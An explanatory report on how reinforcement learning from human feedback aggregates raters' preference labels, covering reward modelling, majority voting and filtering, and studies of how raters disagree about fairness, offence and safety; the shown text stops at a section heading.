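# How preference aggregation handles normative disagreement among human raters

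## What happens to disagreement when raters' labels train one reward model?

Preference aggregation is any procedure that turns many people's judgements into a single label, score or decision. Developers of language models rely on it when they tune a model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Paid raters compare the model's responses, and further training makes the model more likely to produce the kind of response they chose. The raters often disagree. Sometimes this is because one of them has made a mistake. Other disagreements are normative, meaning that the raters understand the task in the same way but hold different standards of what ought to be done, for example on questions of fairness.

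In *Whose Preferences?*, Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024) showed raters pairs of online comments. In one pair, the first comment read "What town do you live in and how many Muslims live there?" and the second was identical except that it asked about Lutherans. Raters were asked whether it would be unfair for a content moderator to delete one comment and keep the other. They could answer that the unequal treatment was unfair, that deleting one particular comment would be easier to justify, or that deleting either comment alone was acceptable.

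Suppose ten raters see the pair of comments and seven call it unfair to delete only one (the numbers are invented). A company whose chatbot advises moderators has to turn those ten answers into one way of responding. In RLHF, the raters would see a moderator's question about the two comments and two candidate responses. Response A advises the moderator to keep both or delete both. Response B says the moderator may delete the comment about Muslims and keep the other. Seven raters prefer A and three prefer B.

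### From raters' choices to a tuned model

The outline of the usual procedure comes from OpenAI's InstructGPT and its predecessors. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors and began with GPT-3, a model that had only learned to continue text. They trained it on example responses the contractors wrote, covering about 13,000 prompts, to produce a starting model that could follow instructions. The contractors then ranked between four and nine model responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four responses contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. Each pair yields a preference label, a record that a rater preferred one response to another for the same prompt.

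The labels train a second network, the reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number. In the last step, which uses no new human ratings, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning shifts the language model towards answers with higher scores. Researchers call the language model the policy at this stage because they treat it as a probability distribution over possible responses.

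Developers now also train on automatic checks where an answer is easy to verify, as in mathematics or programming, but they still use human labels for other tasks. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an engaging story, whose pace and plot no program can mark as correct.

To get from choices to scores, most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption about how scores produce choices. Write x for the prompt and r(x, A) for the score of response A. Then:

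P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(x, A)) / (exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. If the scores are equal, a rater is equally likely to choose either response. If A's score is higher by one, the rater has a 73% chance of choosing A, and if it is higher by two, the chance is 88%.

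Training looks for the scores that make the recorded labels most probable. If y⁺ is the response that the rater preferred and y⁻ the one that the rater rejected, the quantity to minimise is:

loss = −average of log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

The average runs over every label in the dataset. The loss is small when the preferred response has a much higher score, and large when the rejected response does. For the ten raters above, seven labels pull the gap up and three pull it down. The loss is lowest at a gap of about 0.85, where σ of the gap equals 0.7.

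The policy objective then combines the score with a penalty:

maximise: average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The responses y come from the policy π, and π₀ is the starting model. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and β sets how heavily this difference is penalized. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain that the penalty is meant to keep the policy from drifting to responses unlike those on which the reward model is accurate, or collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

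This objective has an exact solution in theory. The best policy multiplies the starting probability of each response by exp(r(x, y)/β) and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. With β at 1, a split of seven to three multiplies the odds of A over B by 7/3, so a starting model that gave the two answers equally often would give A 70% of the time after tuning. With β at 0.1, the multiplier is 7/3 to the tenth power, or about 4,800, and the model would almost never give B, even though three of the ten raters preferred it. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of work that treats RLHF as a kind of voting, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) make the general point that a small gap in scores can move a large amount of probability, so an error in aggregation grows during tuning.

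Some developers leave out the separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues proposed, uses the exact solution backwards. If the best policy follows from the scores, then the scores follow from the policy: r(x, y) equals β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels, since the Bradley–Terry model needs only the gap between two scores. Substituting into the loss gives:

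loss = −average of log σ(β log(π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)) − β log(π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)))

With direct preference optimization (DPO), the developer trains the policy directly on the preference labels instead of training a reward model first. This is simpler to engineer, but it uses the same pooled labels and makes the same assumption about how people choose, so it gives a minority of raters no additional protection.

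### Where the disagreement gets lost

Dissenting judgments can be lost before any reward model is trained, most simply when only one rater labels each comparison. Ouyang and colleagues did this for most of their comparisons to reduce costs. When they measured agreement, their contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so a second rater would have chosen differently on roughly one comparison in four. A dataset with one label per comparison doesn't show which ones those were. Some disagreement can still reach the reward model if different raters label similar comparisons in opposite ways, but nobody can then tell whether the raters disagreed about the question or one of them was careless.

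Developers who pay for several labels per item usually then take a majority vote, which *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes as standard practice in training reward models. A seven-to-three vote for A becomes a single label for A, the same label that a ten-to-none vote would produce. With all ten labels from the seven-to-three vote in the data, the loss was lowest at a score gap of 0.85. With only the majority label, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, and only the limits of the network, the length of training and what the network learns from other items restrict the gap.

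Other developers discard contested items or outlying ratings. *HelpSteer2* (2024), which documents a public dataset from NVIDIA, reports that up to five people rated each sample and that the company kept only the three ratings that agreed most. Filtering removed about half of all ratings. The paper acknowledges that raters may differ because of "inherent subjectivity or individual preferences" rather than because they misunderstood the task.

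Wang and colleagues followed a similar rule for the successor dataset. Their raters compared two responses on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The researchers kept the three closest ratings for each item and discarded the item if those three lay more than two points apart, on the grounds that the task was "overly subjective" or that raters had missed something. Otherwise, they averaged the three ratings and rounded the result. If five raters give −3, −2, 2, 2 and 3, the rule keeps 2, 2 and 3 and records a clear preference for the second response. The finished dataset does not show that two of the five raters preferred the first response, one of them strongly.

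In the finished data, the raters appear to agree closely. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, and they credit the filtering for part of it. Zhang and colleagues put the discarded ratings back into HelpSteer2 and found 0.39. The two figures come from different datasets with different rating formats, so the gap between them does not measure the filter's effect. It is still a reason to distrust agreement statistics computed after disagreement has been removed.

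Even if a developer keeps every label from every rater, the reward model must give each response a single score. A gap of 0.85 between the scores of responses A and B could come from a pool in which seven people firmly prefer A and three firmly prefer B, or equally from ten people who all lean slightly towards A and would each choose it seven times in ten. The difference matters to anyone deciding what the chatbot should do, but the loss does not use raters' identities, so it cannot separate the two cases. With more than two responses, the scores must also reconcile many such splits at once. In an idealised setting, they do this in the same way as the Borda count, a voting rule.

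### Four reasons why raters differ

Whether any of this is a regrettable loss depends on why the raters disagreed. Zhang and colleagues read contested items from two datasets and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories. These fall roughly under four sources, which differ in what would resolve the disagreement.

Some disagreement comes from error. One prompt asked for an algorithm to find a generator of a mathematical group, and a response offered the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers instead. A rater who misses the mistake may well prefer that response, but pointing it out would end the disagreement.

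Disagreement over an ambiguous request is different, because both raters may be right. One user wrote to a model, "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program). One response described itself as robust and scalable, while the other printed a command prompt and waited for input. Each response fits a sensible reading of the request, and asking the user would show which one they wanted.

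Raters also disagree about matters of taste. When two responses each gave a recipe for refried beans in the style of the nonsense poem "Jabberwocky", raters liked different ones. Nobody has to settle this disagreement, and a model that knew its user could give each person the version they prefer.

The remaining source of disagreement is norms. In one example, a user asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response said that physical discipline is not acceptable, and the other listed some ways to do it. Two raters can agree on what the user meant and what each response says, and still disagree about whether a model should give such advice. Correcting errors or clarifying the request would not resolve that disagreement.

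Zhang and colleagues often found several of these sources behind a single disagreement. A preference label does not record the reason for the choice, so an error and a moral objection affect the loss in the same way.

Norms can conflict deeply, and fairness is an example. A fairness norm is a standard for how one ought to treat people or groups relative to one another, and a familiar one is to treat similar cases similarly. Dorner, Peychev and colleagues (2022) generated the comment pairs that Lerner and colleagues later used. Their paper, *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing*, applies a formal version of this norm, called individual fairness, to a system's inputs. Individual fairness supports response A for the comments about Muslims and Lutherans if the comments really are similar, but similarity is difficult to judge. Dorner and colleagues note that two biographies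 that differ only in gender may count as similar for a job application but not on a dating site. They also note that changing one word, "old" to "gay", makes a complaint that a film is "so old" toxic.

Under another norm, groups in unequal positions may be owed unequal treatment, since the same words can harm one group more than another. A supporter could argue that asking how many Muslims live in a town sounds like a threat where Muslims already face hostility, that the question about Lutherans does not, and that a moderator who deletes only the first is being fair to the people who would be harmed. An opponent will answer that fairness rules out moderation that depends on who is mentioned. However, a vote for response B isn't enough to tell which norm a rater applied, because a rater could fully accept the norm of similar treatment and deny that these two comments are alike.

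### The assumption that raters are interchangeable

The standard method does not make this distinction. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) describe its premise that there is one true reward function, which people's preferences reflect with some noise. Under that premise, raters are interchangeable observers of the same thing, like several thermometers in one room. If two raters disagree, at least one is wrong, so it is reasonable to average their labels, take a majority vote, or filter out unreliable raters.

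For many chatbot requests, it is accurate enough to treat disagreement among raters as error. If five raters each have an 80% chance of spotting the better of two computer programs, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 94% of the time. It would also be undesirable for a model to reproduce every division of opinion. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half the population believes, which a model should know about but not assert in half of its answers.

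Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into five groups and trained reward models on the labels of four groups at a time. The models were only slightly less accurate at predicting the choices of the group left out (69.6%) than those of the contractors they had learned from (72.4%). A separate set of raters, who had produced no training data, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original contractors. Screening does not seem to explain this similarity. OpenAI had selected the original contractors partly for their agreement with the researchers, but the new raters had not been screened and agreed with one another 77% of the time, slightly more often than the original contractors did.

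These results are averages over ordinary requests, most of them for a piece of writing, an idea or an answer, and the new raters came from the same vendors as the old. Ouyang and colleagues called for more study of inputs on which people disagree about the desired behaviour. They also doubted that the average rater is always the right target, and suggested that developers might give more weight to raters from a minority group when a text disproportionately affects that group. If raters disagree about the two comments on Muslims and Lutherans because they hold different norms, adding raters would show more exactly how this pool divides, but it would not bring the result closer to a truth that all of them were trying to observe. A company that hired a different pool could get a different answer.

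## How do raters disagree about what is fair?

In most research on disagreement among raters, the raters judge how toxic or offensive a text is. Lerner and colleagues asked about fairness directly. They asked 1,000 people in the United States whether a moderator may treat two similar comments differently, and how the average American would answer. Answers differed only slightly between the groups they compared, and later studies of related judgements suggest that most disagreement is between people in the same group.

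### A survey of contested comments

Dorner and colleagues had already collected answers on 6,902 comment pairs, but their dataset was poorly suited to studying disagreement. Raters could label as many pairs as they liked, so a few people may have supplied much of the data. For most pairs, raters only guessed what the average American would think and didn't give their own opinion.

Lerner and colleagues therefore collected new answers from 1,000 raters, 500 each from Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific, two websites where people do short tasks for pay. Each rater received 20 pairs of comments. Raters had four possible answers because those who thought deleting one comment was easier to justify had to say which one.

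The researchers deliberately chose pairs that had divided people before. They removed pairs whose comments were not really similar, then kept the 1,500 with the highest unalikeability, a measure of how varied a set of answers is:

u = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + p₄²)

Here p₁ to p₄ are the shares of raters who chose each answer, and u is the chance that two answers drawn at random with replacement differ. It is 0 when everyone agrees and 0.75 when the raters split evenly across all four answers. Suppose seven of ten raters call it unfair to delete only one of the comments about Muslims and Lutherans, and the other three each pick a different one of the remaining answers. Then u is 1 − (0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01), or 0.48. If those three raters all pick the same answer, u falls to 0.42.

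In the new survey, the median pair had an unalikeability of 0.56 for raters' own opinions, compared with a median of about 0.20 in the older dataset. We can therefore use the survey to see how people divide over difficult cases, but not to estimate how often raters disagree about fairness in general. Even on these pairs, equal treatment was the most popular answer. On Mechanical Turk, about 56% of answers were that deleting only one comment is unfair, and the rest were split roughly evenly among the other three options.

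Some pairs split the raters almost as evenly as possible. In one, with u = 0.74, one comment asked whether the reader wanted women to withhold sex, and the other asked the same about men. But raters were unanimous about a jibe that someone's complaint "made more sense in the original Russian" and a version that replaced Russian with Chinese. Pairs that compared different kinds of group, such as Catholics and women, divided raters more than pairs that compared two religions or two races, perhaps because raters found it harder to accept that the comments were alike.

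### Which raters gave different answers

For the main analysis, Lerner and colleagues combined the three answers that accept unequal treatment into one category, "not unfair". They used logistic regression to estimate how the odds of a "not unfair" answer varied with the rater's gender, race, age, politics, education and LGBTQ+ identity. The odds are the share of "not unfair" answers divided by the share of "unfair" ones. An odds ratio below 1 means a group wanted equal treatment more often than the group in brackets.

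| Group (compared with) | Rater's own opinion | Guess about the average American |
|---|---|---|
| Men (women) | 1.01 | 0.97 |
| White (non-white) | 0.94 | 0.91* |
| 38 and over (under 38) | 0.85* | 1.27* |
| Independents (Democrats) | 0.81* | 0.68* |
| Republicans (Democrats) | 1.10 | 1.13* |
| No high school (bachelor's degree or more) | 0.56* | 0.46* |
| High school (bachelor's degree or more) | 0.79* | 0.72* |
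| LGBTQ+ (other raters) | 0.94 | 1.25* |

An asterisk marks a difference that is statistically significant at the 5% level.

Raters with a degree were more willing than others to accept unequal treatment. The largest difference in the table is for people who had not finished high school, but they made up only 0.7% of the sample, about seven people. Independents wanted equal treatment more often than Democrats did, while Republicans and Democrats did not differ significantly in their own opinions.

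The paper's text contradicts its own results table on age. In the table, raters aged 38 and over were more likely to want equal treatment themselves and less likely to think the average American would. The text attributes both tendencies to younger raters. The figures above follow the table.

These differences are smaller than they may look. Suppose Democrats gave a "not unfair" answer 44% of the time, about the overall rate on Mechanical Turk. An odds ratio of 0.81 would then put independents at 39%. If raters split at those rates on every pair, a Democrat and an independent would disagree 48.7% of the time, compared with an average of 48.4% for two people with the same politics, so knowing raters' politics would be almost no help in predicting whether they agree.

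Whether the two comments differed in gender, race or religion mattered more than most facts about the rater. The odds of a "not unfair" answer for comments that mentioned different genders were 0.68 times those for comments that mentioned different races. Raters treated religion much like race (odds ratio 0.98, not a significant difference). People seem to apply a norm of equal treatment more readily to men and women than to racial or religious groups, although the comparison does not adjust for differences in wording and topic between the pairs.

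The significance tests for groups of raters may also be unreliable, because the regression treats the survey's roughly 20,000 answers as independent even though each person gave 20 of them. A few people with unusual but consistent opinions can then look like a lot of evidence about their group. The usual remedy is to give each rater a separate term in the model to account for that person's general tendency.

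Adding a term for each rater can change conclusions about group differences. Pei and Jurgens (2023) reported that raters' demographics affected how offensive they found comments in a dataset called POPQUORN. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) reanalysed those ratings with a term for each rater and found no general effect of any rater characteristic, either there or in a second dataset on hate speech. The method pushes small effects towards zero, so weak group differences could still exist. However, the differences reported in the fairness survey are also weak and might disappear under the same analysis.

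Even a reliable difference between groups would not show which norm caused it. In the fairness survey, 8.5% of raters wanted equal treatment for every pair of comments they saw. Many of them explained that they opposed all moderation. Someone who wanted moderators to delete both comments would give the same answers, but would want a chatbot to give a moderator the opposite advice.

### Guesses about the average American

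Several of the significant differences in the table appear only in the second column, which covers what raters thought the average American would answer. White and non-white raters, Republicans and Democrats, and LGBTQ+ raters and others all differed significantly in these predictions but not in their own opinions. LGBTQ+ raters, for example, were less likely than others to expect the average American to want equal treatment.

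What the average American thinks is a factual question that a good poll could answer. Two raters with the same fairness norm can guess differently because they have met different people or read different news. Differences that appear only in the second column are therefore evidence about how groups see their country, not evidence that they hold different norms.

Most raters believed that the average American agreed with them. Their own opinions matched their guesses about the average American 73% of the time among LGBTQ+ raters and 90% of the time among raters over 67. On individual pairs, however, raters could disagree much more in their opinions than in their guesses. One pair was a comment ending "God bless America" and the same comment with "Allah" instead of "God". Raters were divided in their own opinions (u was 0.63) but almost agreed about the average American's (0.14). A developer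 who asked only about the average American would conclude that this pair was uncontroversial.

### Models trained on each group's answers

If groups of raters answer differently, models trained on their answers might differ too. Lerner and colleagues tested this with classifiers built on BERT, a small language model that was already old in 2024. Each classifier reads a pair of comments and predicts whether a rater will call it unfair to treat them unequally.

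The classifiers could not learn from the new survey alone. Their balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on "unfair" and "not unfair" answers, was close to the 50% expected by chance. The researchers therefore added pairs from the older dataset, where most raters had only guessed what the average American would think. All the classifiers therefore predict those guesses, so the experiments do not test whether models pick up raters' own fairness norms.

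The researchers trained a classifier for each gender, racial group, age group and political group, plus a control on everyone's answers. They repeated this with 20 random splits of the data. On a test set drawn from all raters, the classifiers for different genders, races and age groups differed in accuracy by more than chance would explain.

The classifiers did not reliably do best on the group that trained them. The classifier trained on white raters had a balanced accuracy of 58.4% on non-white raters' answers, compared with 55.6% for the classifier trained on non-white raters. The classifier trained on raters under 38 predicted older raters' answers slightly better than the classifier trained on older raters did (62.9% and 59.1%). Every classifier in the political comparison predicted Independents' answers more accurately than those of Democrats or Republicans.

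The paper suggests that some groups may be easier to predict because they supplied more data or agreed more among themselves. Either could also explain why the classifiers differ in accuracy. A classifier trained on fewer examples will usually do worse, even if its raters hold the same views as everyone else. These results show that the choice of raters affects a model's performance, but not whether it affects which judgements the model learns.

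In a second experiment, the researchers combined the group classifiers into an ensemble that judged each comment pair by majority vote. Each classifier had one vote, so a group with few labels counted as much as a group with many, whereas the control gave every label the same weight. The test covered 24 intersections of gender, race, age and politics, such as non-white independent men under 38. The ensemble did significantly better than the control for nine of them and significantly worse for none.

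Balanced accuracy improved most for non-white Republican women aged 38 and over, rising from 44.7% to 54.8%, but that group had only five raters. Two of the other significant improvements left the ensemble within two percentage points of guessing.

These gains may come from combining several networks rather than from equal weighting. Combining networks often improves predictions regardless of how they were trained, because their mistakes partly cancel out. The ensemble also improved results for well-represented groups, including white Democratic women aged 38 and over (from 60.6% to 64.0%), which fits this explanation. A fairer test would compare it with an ensemble of the same size whose members were trained on random samples of all the labels.

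### Judgements with money at stake

Nobody in the fairness survey stood to gain or lose from their answer, and people may judge differently when a rule will apply to them. *Fairness Preferences, Actual and Hypothetical* (Peng, Naecker et al., 2020) describes a planned experiment to measure the difference. In it, 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers would transcribe lines of handwriting for a base payment, then vote between schemes for distributing a bonus. Half would vote on a hypothetical bonus, and the other half would know that one of their votes would decide real payments. Within each half, some workers would also see how much each scheme would pay out across the group.

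Pay is a useful test case because reasonable fairness norms can conflict over it. One norm holds that people who do the same amount of work should receive the same pay, regardless of group. Another holds that people who receive the same pay should have done the same amount of work, regardless of group. Peng and colleagues adapt a known result about prediction algorithms to show that no pay scheme based on imperfect measurements of output can guarantee both when the groups differ in their work or pay. Someone then has to choose which norm to compromise, and in the experiment the workers themselves would have been asked.

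The paper describes only the plan, and no results seem to have followed. They might have resembled those of an earlier study, *Paying CrowdWorkers for Collaborative Work*, in which d'Eon, Goh and colleagues (2019) asked Mechanical Turk workers about ways to divide the payment for an audio transcription task. The workers could tell fair divisions from unfair ones but leaned towards those that paid them more. Raters who expected a moderator to delete their own comments might likewise answer differently from the people in the fairness survey.

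### Attitudes and offence

Age, race and education are rough proxies for what people believe. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, measured beliefs directly, though they asked raters to judge offensiveness and racism instead of unequal treatment. In the first of two US studies, 641 raters judged 15 social media posts and then completed questionnaires on subjects such as free speech, the harm of hate speech and respect for tradition. One questionnaire, which the researchers call a scale of racist beliefs, measures denial of racial inequality and resentment towards minorities.

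For posts that expressed prejudice against Black people, raters' beliefs predicted their ratings much better than their race did. Raters who scored higher for racist beliefs tended to find the posts less racist (r = −0.57), a correlation that corresponds to about a third of the variation in raters' average ratings. Raters who more strongly supported unrestricted offensive speech also tended to find them less racist (r = −0.47). Black and white raters did not differ significantly in how racist they found these posts, but Black raters found them slightly more offensive, averaging 3.85 out of 5 compared with 3.59 among white raters.

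Conservative raters judged the prejudiced posts less racist than liberals did, but they judged harmless posts in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans, somewhat more racist. In a second study with 173 raters and 571 posts, conservatives also found posts in this dialect more offensive. Because the direction of the difference depends on the post, a developer can't correct for it by adding a fixed amount to a rater's scores.

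Sap and colleagues also looked for signs of these attitudes in Perspective API, a commercial system that scores text for toxicity. On prejudiced posts, its scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who scored high for racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with those of people who scored low. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and they describe this analysis as a pilot, so the result is tentative evidence that a trained system can pick up the attitudes of some raters more than others.

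In *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), 123 raters in the United States each judged the safety of the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. The researchers balanced recruitment by age and ethnicity and removed 19 raters for poor work, leaving 104 judgements of each conversation, compared with three to five in most datasets. In a companion set, raters in the United States and India judged 990 conversations.

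With so many judgements, we can see what a majority vote discards. Just over 60% of individual ratings called a conversation safe, 33% called it unsafe and the rest were unsure. Google's own safety experts disagreed with the majority of raters on 34% of conversations, usually because the experts were stricter. They judged 30% of conversations unsafe that the majority considered safe, and the reverse happened for only 4%.

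The raters did not divide neatly by ethnicity either. Aroyo and colleagues measured agreement within each ethnic group. Latine raters agreed most by a standard measure of reliability, but white raters had the highest share of people who chose the most popular answer. The amount of agreement within a group therefore depends on the statistic, which makes it difficult to speak of a group's opinion.

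The 19 excluded raters included people who had given every conversation the same label, which is often a sign that someone is not reading. In the fairness survey, however, some raters gave the same answer throughout because they sincerely opposed moderation. A routine check for careless work can therefore remove a minority norm from the data before anyone counts votes. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that separating sincere beliefs from noise needs more work.

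### Disagreement within groups

A 2023 analysis of eight datasets found that characteristics such as age, gender, income and politics explained only a limited part of the variation between raters, according to *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025).

The most extensive recent estimate, from *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026), also covers culture. The researchers searched for safety datasets that recorded both raters' demographics and some indication of where they came from. Only eight of 1,062 candidates qualified, with ratings of toxic comments, chatbot conversations and generated images. The researchers assigned raters to cultural zones, which are groups of countries with similar answers to the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll.

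They began with a model that treats each rating as a sum:

rating = overall average + rater's tendency + item's tendency + remainder

The rater's tendency captures how strict a person is across all items, and the item's tendency captures how harmful people generally find that item. Adding age, gender and, where available, ethnicity to the model reduced the variation in strictness between raters by an average of 5.25%. Cultural zones, tested separately, reduced it by 5.08%. Each addition improved the model significantly in six of the eight datasets, so the group differences are real, but about 95% of the variation remained after accounting for demographics.

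Group differences still matter. The 5% figure concerns how strict people are overall, so a group that is stricter about some items and more lenient about others, such as the conservatives in the study by Sap and colleagues, may look average. On particular items, a cultural difference can be large enough to reverse the result. Saakyan and colleagues estimate that for about 10% of the items they examined, raters chosen without regard to culture would give a "safe" label even though people with one set of cultural values would consider the item unsafe.

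Maurer and colleagues also found that group differences could depend on the text. In POPQUORN, the number of hateful words in a comment made little difference to how young raters' judgements compared with one another, but it affected judgements more strongly as raters got older. Most of the effects that remained in their analysis concerned the wording of the comments. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) reports a similar result for English and Spanish tweets, where differences between groups of raters seemed secondary to the content of the tweet. The patterns also varied considerably between datasets, so a finding about age or gender on one platform may not hold on another.

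All of this later work concerns harm or offence, and raters generally judged one item at a time. It is unknown whether the same proportions apply to fairness, although the small odds ratios in the survey of comment pairs suggest they might. A developer who recruits equal numbers of men and women, or of younger and older people, can still end up with a pool in which almost everyone holds the same fairness norm. Asking raters about their values would be a more direct check. Saakyan and colleagues note that moral values predict safety ratings better than broad demographics do, but are expensive and difficult to collect at scale, which is one reason researchers still rely on demographics.

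## When is a disagreement a real conflict of norms?

Suppose three raters compare the two responses to the moderator's question about Muslims and Lutherans. Two prefer response A, which advises equal treatment, and one prefers response B, which lets the moderator delete only the comment about Muslims. They may disagree about fairness, but that explanation requires three things that a two-to-one vote is not evidence of: that each rater has a stable view, understands the question as the others do, and thinks the rejected response is wrong and not just slightly worse.

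### Would the raters give the same answer again?

The simplest check is to ask the same people the same question again later, which measures test–retest reliability. Researchers seldom do this. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a count of more than 80,000 papers in the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language processing, of which only 56 reported test–retest reliability.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports one of the few tests of whether people repeat their own preference labels. Ten people compared pairs of chatbot responses to their own past questions, then judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same response 68% of the time overall, 74% when they had first called it "much better", and 59% when they had first called it "slightly better". The test covered only 75 comparisons, none chosen to raise moral questions, and some people who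 changed their answer may have switched to "about the same" rather than to the other response.

We would see a repeat rate of 68% if every rater had a favourite in each comparison and chose it 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Three raters who all had the same favourite would then split two to one on 48% of comparisons, and those items would look contested even though the raters' preferences did not differ.

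Some disagreements shrink when raters score the same texts again. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), raters scored how subjective texts were, and their first scores for a subset of 250 texts were barely correlated. When two of the raters rescored these texts, the correlation between their scores rose to 0.68, which was higher than the correlation between either rater's old and new scores. Part of that rise may be regression to the mean, because the subset included texts on which the first scores had been unusually far apart.

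A rater who switches from A to B may have thought harder about fairness in the meantime, so a changed answer isn't always a sign of noise. One practitioner interviewed for *Data Annotation as Measurement* pointed out that a person's understanding of a concept changes as they label data.

### From non-attitudes to genuine preferences

Political scientists met this problem long before RLHF. In 1964, Philip Converse reported that people asked the same political questions months apart often gave nearly random answers. Such answers became known as non-attitudes, because the people who gave them seemed to have no opinion to report.

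Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that preference labels have the same weakness and that developers should check for it before deciding how to combine them. They place raters' answers on a spectrum by how much each reveals about the rater's values. A non-attitude reveals nothing, because the rater has no view and answers only to complete the task. A constructed preference is weak evidence, because the rater forms it on the spot from whatever stands out. Genuine preferences reveal the most, though even these can be only partly formed. They also allow for measurement artifacts, such as a high score from someone who did not read the response.

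They propose four comparisons to tell these apart:

- the same item at different times, where large changes suggest a non-attitude;
- the same request in different words, where changes suggest a constructed preference;
- the same two responses in the opposite order, where changes suggest careless work;
- different items that involve the same value, where changes suggest that the rater has no coherent position.

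The researchers tried the comparison over time on PRISM, a dataset in which about 1,500 people from 75 countries scored chatbot responses. They found 44 cases in which one person's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. They classed 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

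We can learn little about norms from these results. Only four of the 44 cases involved contested values, and the researchers classed none of those four as a non-attitude. One of their criteria was whether someone could plausibly have a preference, so they predictably classed greetings as non-attitudes. And because they examined only inconsistent scores, we can't infer from the 57% share of non-attitudes how common non-attitudes are among all ratings.

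The comparison of wordings used PluriHarms, in which 100 people in the United States rated prompts from 0 to 100 for harmfulness. Three pairs of prompts seemed to the researchers to make the same request in different words. In 16.7% of cases, a rater's two scores for a pair differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to raise the reactor's power while suppressing automatic shutdown.

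It is hard to see what norm could justify that difference, but the test depends on the prompts being equivalent, and a single researcher decided that they were. On average, raters scored the first reactor prompt 15 points higher than the second, so many may have seen a difference that the researcher did not.

### Does filtering remove noise or dissent?

The paper reports that filtering out inconsistent raters changes the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of the prompts in PluriHarms. Whether the original verdicts on those prompts were products of noise depends on what the filter measures.

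Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and calculated a ratio for each rater and theme:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / variance expected in random sets of that rater's scores

A rater with a low ratio gives similar scores to prompts on the same theme. On average, the half of raters with lower ratios scored prompts 13.2 points higher for harm than the other half. The researchers then simulated small panels by repeatedly drawing five raters for each prompt and taking a majority vote, counting scores above 50 as harmful. They compared panels drawn from all raters with panels drawn from only one half.

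In the appendix, the verdict changes for 17 prompts when only the more consistent half of the raters votes, and for 11 when only the less consistent half does. The appendix does not give the total number of prompts, so it is unclear how these counts lead to 18.6%. It also doesn't include a comparison with a random half of the raters, which would show how many verdicts change just because different people are voting.

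More seriously, the ratio never compares two answers from the same rater to the same question. Imagine a rater who thinks a chatbot should give adults facts about illegal drugs but should never help someone drug another person. She rates five prompts about drugs, giving 10 to the three that ask for facts and 90 to the two that ask for help drugging someone. If her scores across the whole dataset are half 10s and half 90s, her ratio for drugs is about 1.2. The researchers read a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent preferences, yet she has applied a clear rule and might give the same scores next month. A rater who gives 90 to every prompt about drugs has a ratio of zero and passes the filter.

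So filtering by this measure could remove people with unusual but sincere views, especially those who draw distinctions within a theme. In PluriHarms, raters with higher ratios tended to be more lenient (r = −0.65 between the ratio and the average harm score). Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable judgements bias the labels towards leniency, but the same correlation would appear if lenient raters condemned only the worst prompts in each theme while strict raters condemned nearly all of them.

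*PluriHarms* (2026), the paper that introduced the dataset, also gives some reason to doubt that the disagreement is mostly noise. In its experiments, predictions that took account of the individual rater were more accurate than predictions based on the consensus, which would not happen if people scored at random. However, a method could achieve this just by learning how strict each rater is, so the result does not prove that raters have settled views on particular themes.

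A direct test would be to ask the excluded raters to score the same prompts again. The filter would have removed a point of view if they repeated their scores, and noise if their scores changed. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that some apparent inconsistencies may reflect idiosyncratic values, and they leave open whether filtering improves a reward model. They also found that demographics and politics barely predicted a rater's ratio, so a filter might barely change a pool's demographic make-up. That would not protect a minority norm, because people in the same demographic group often disagree.

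### Could the rater's state explain the answer?

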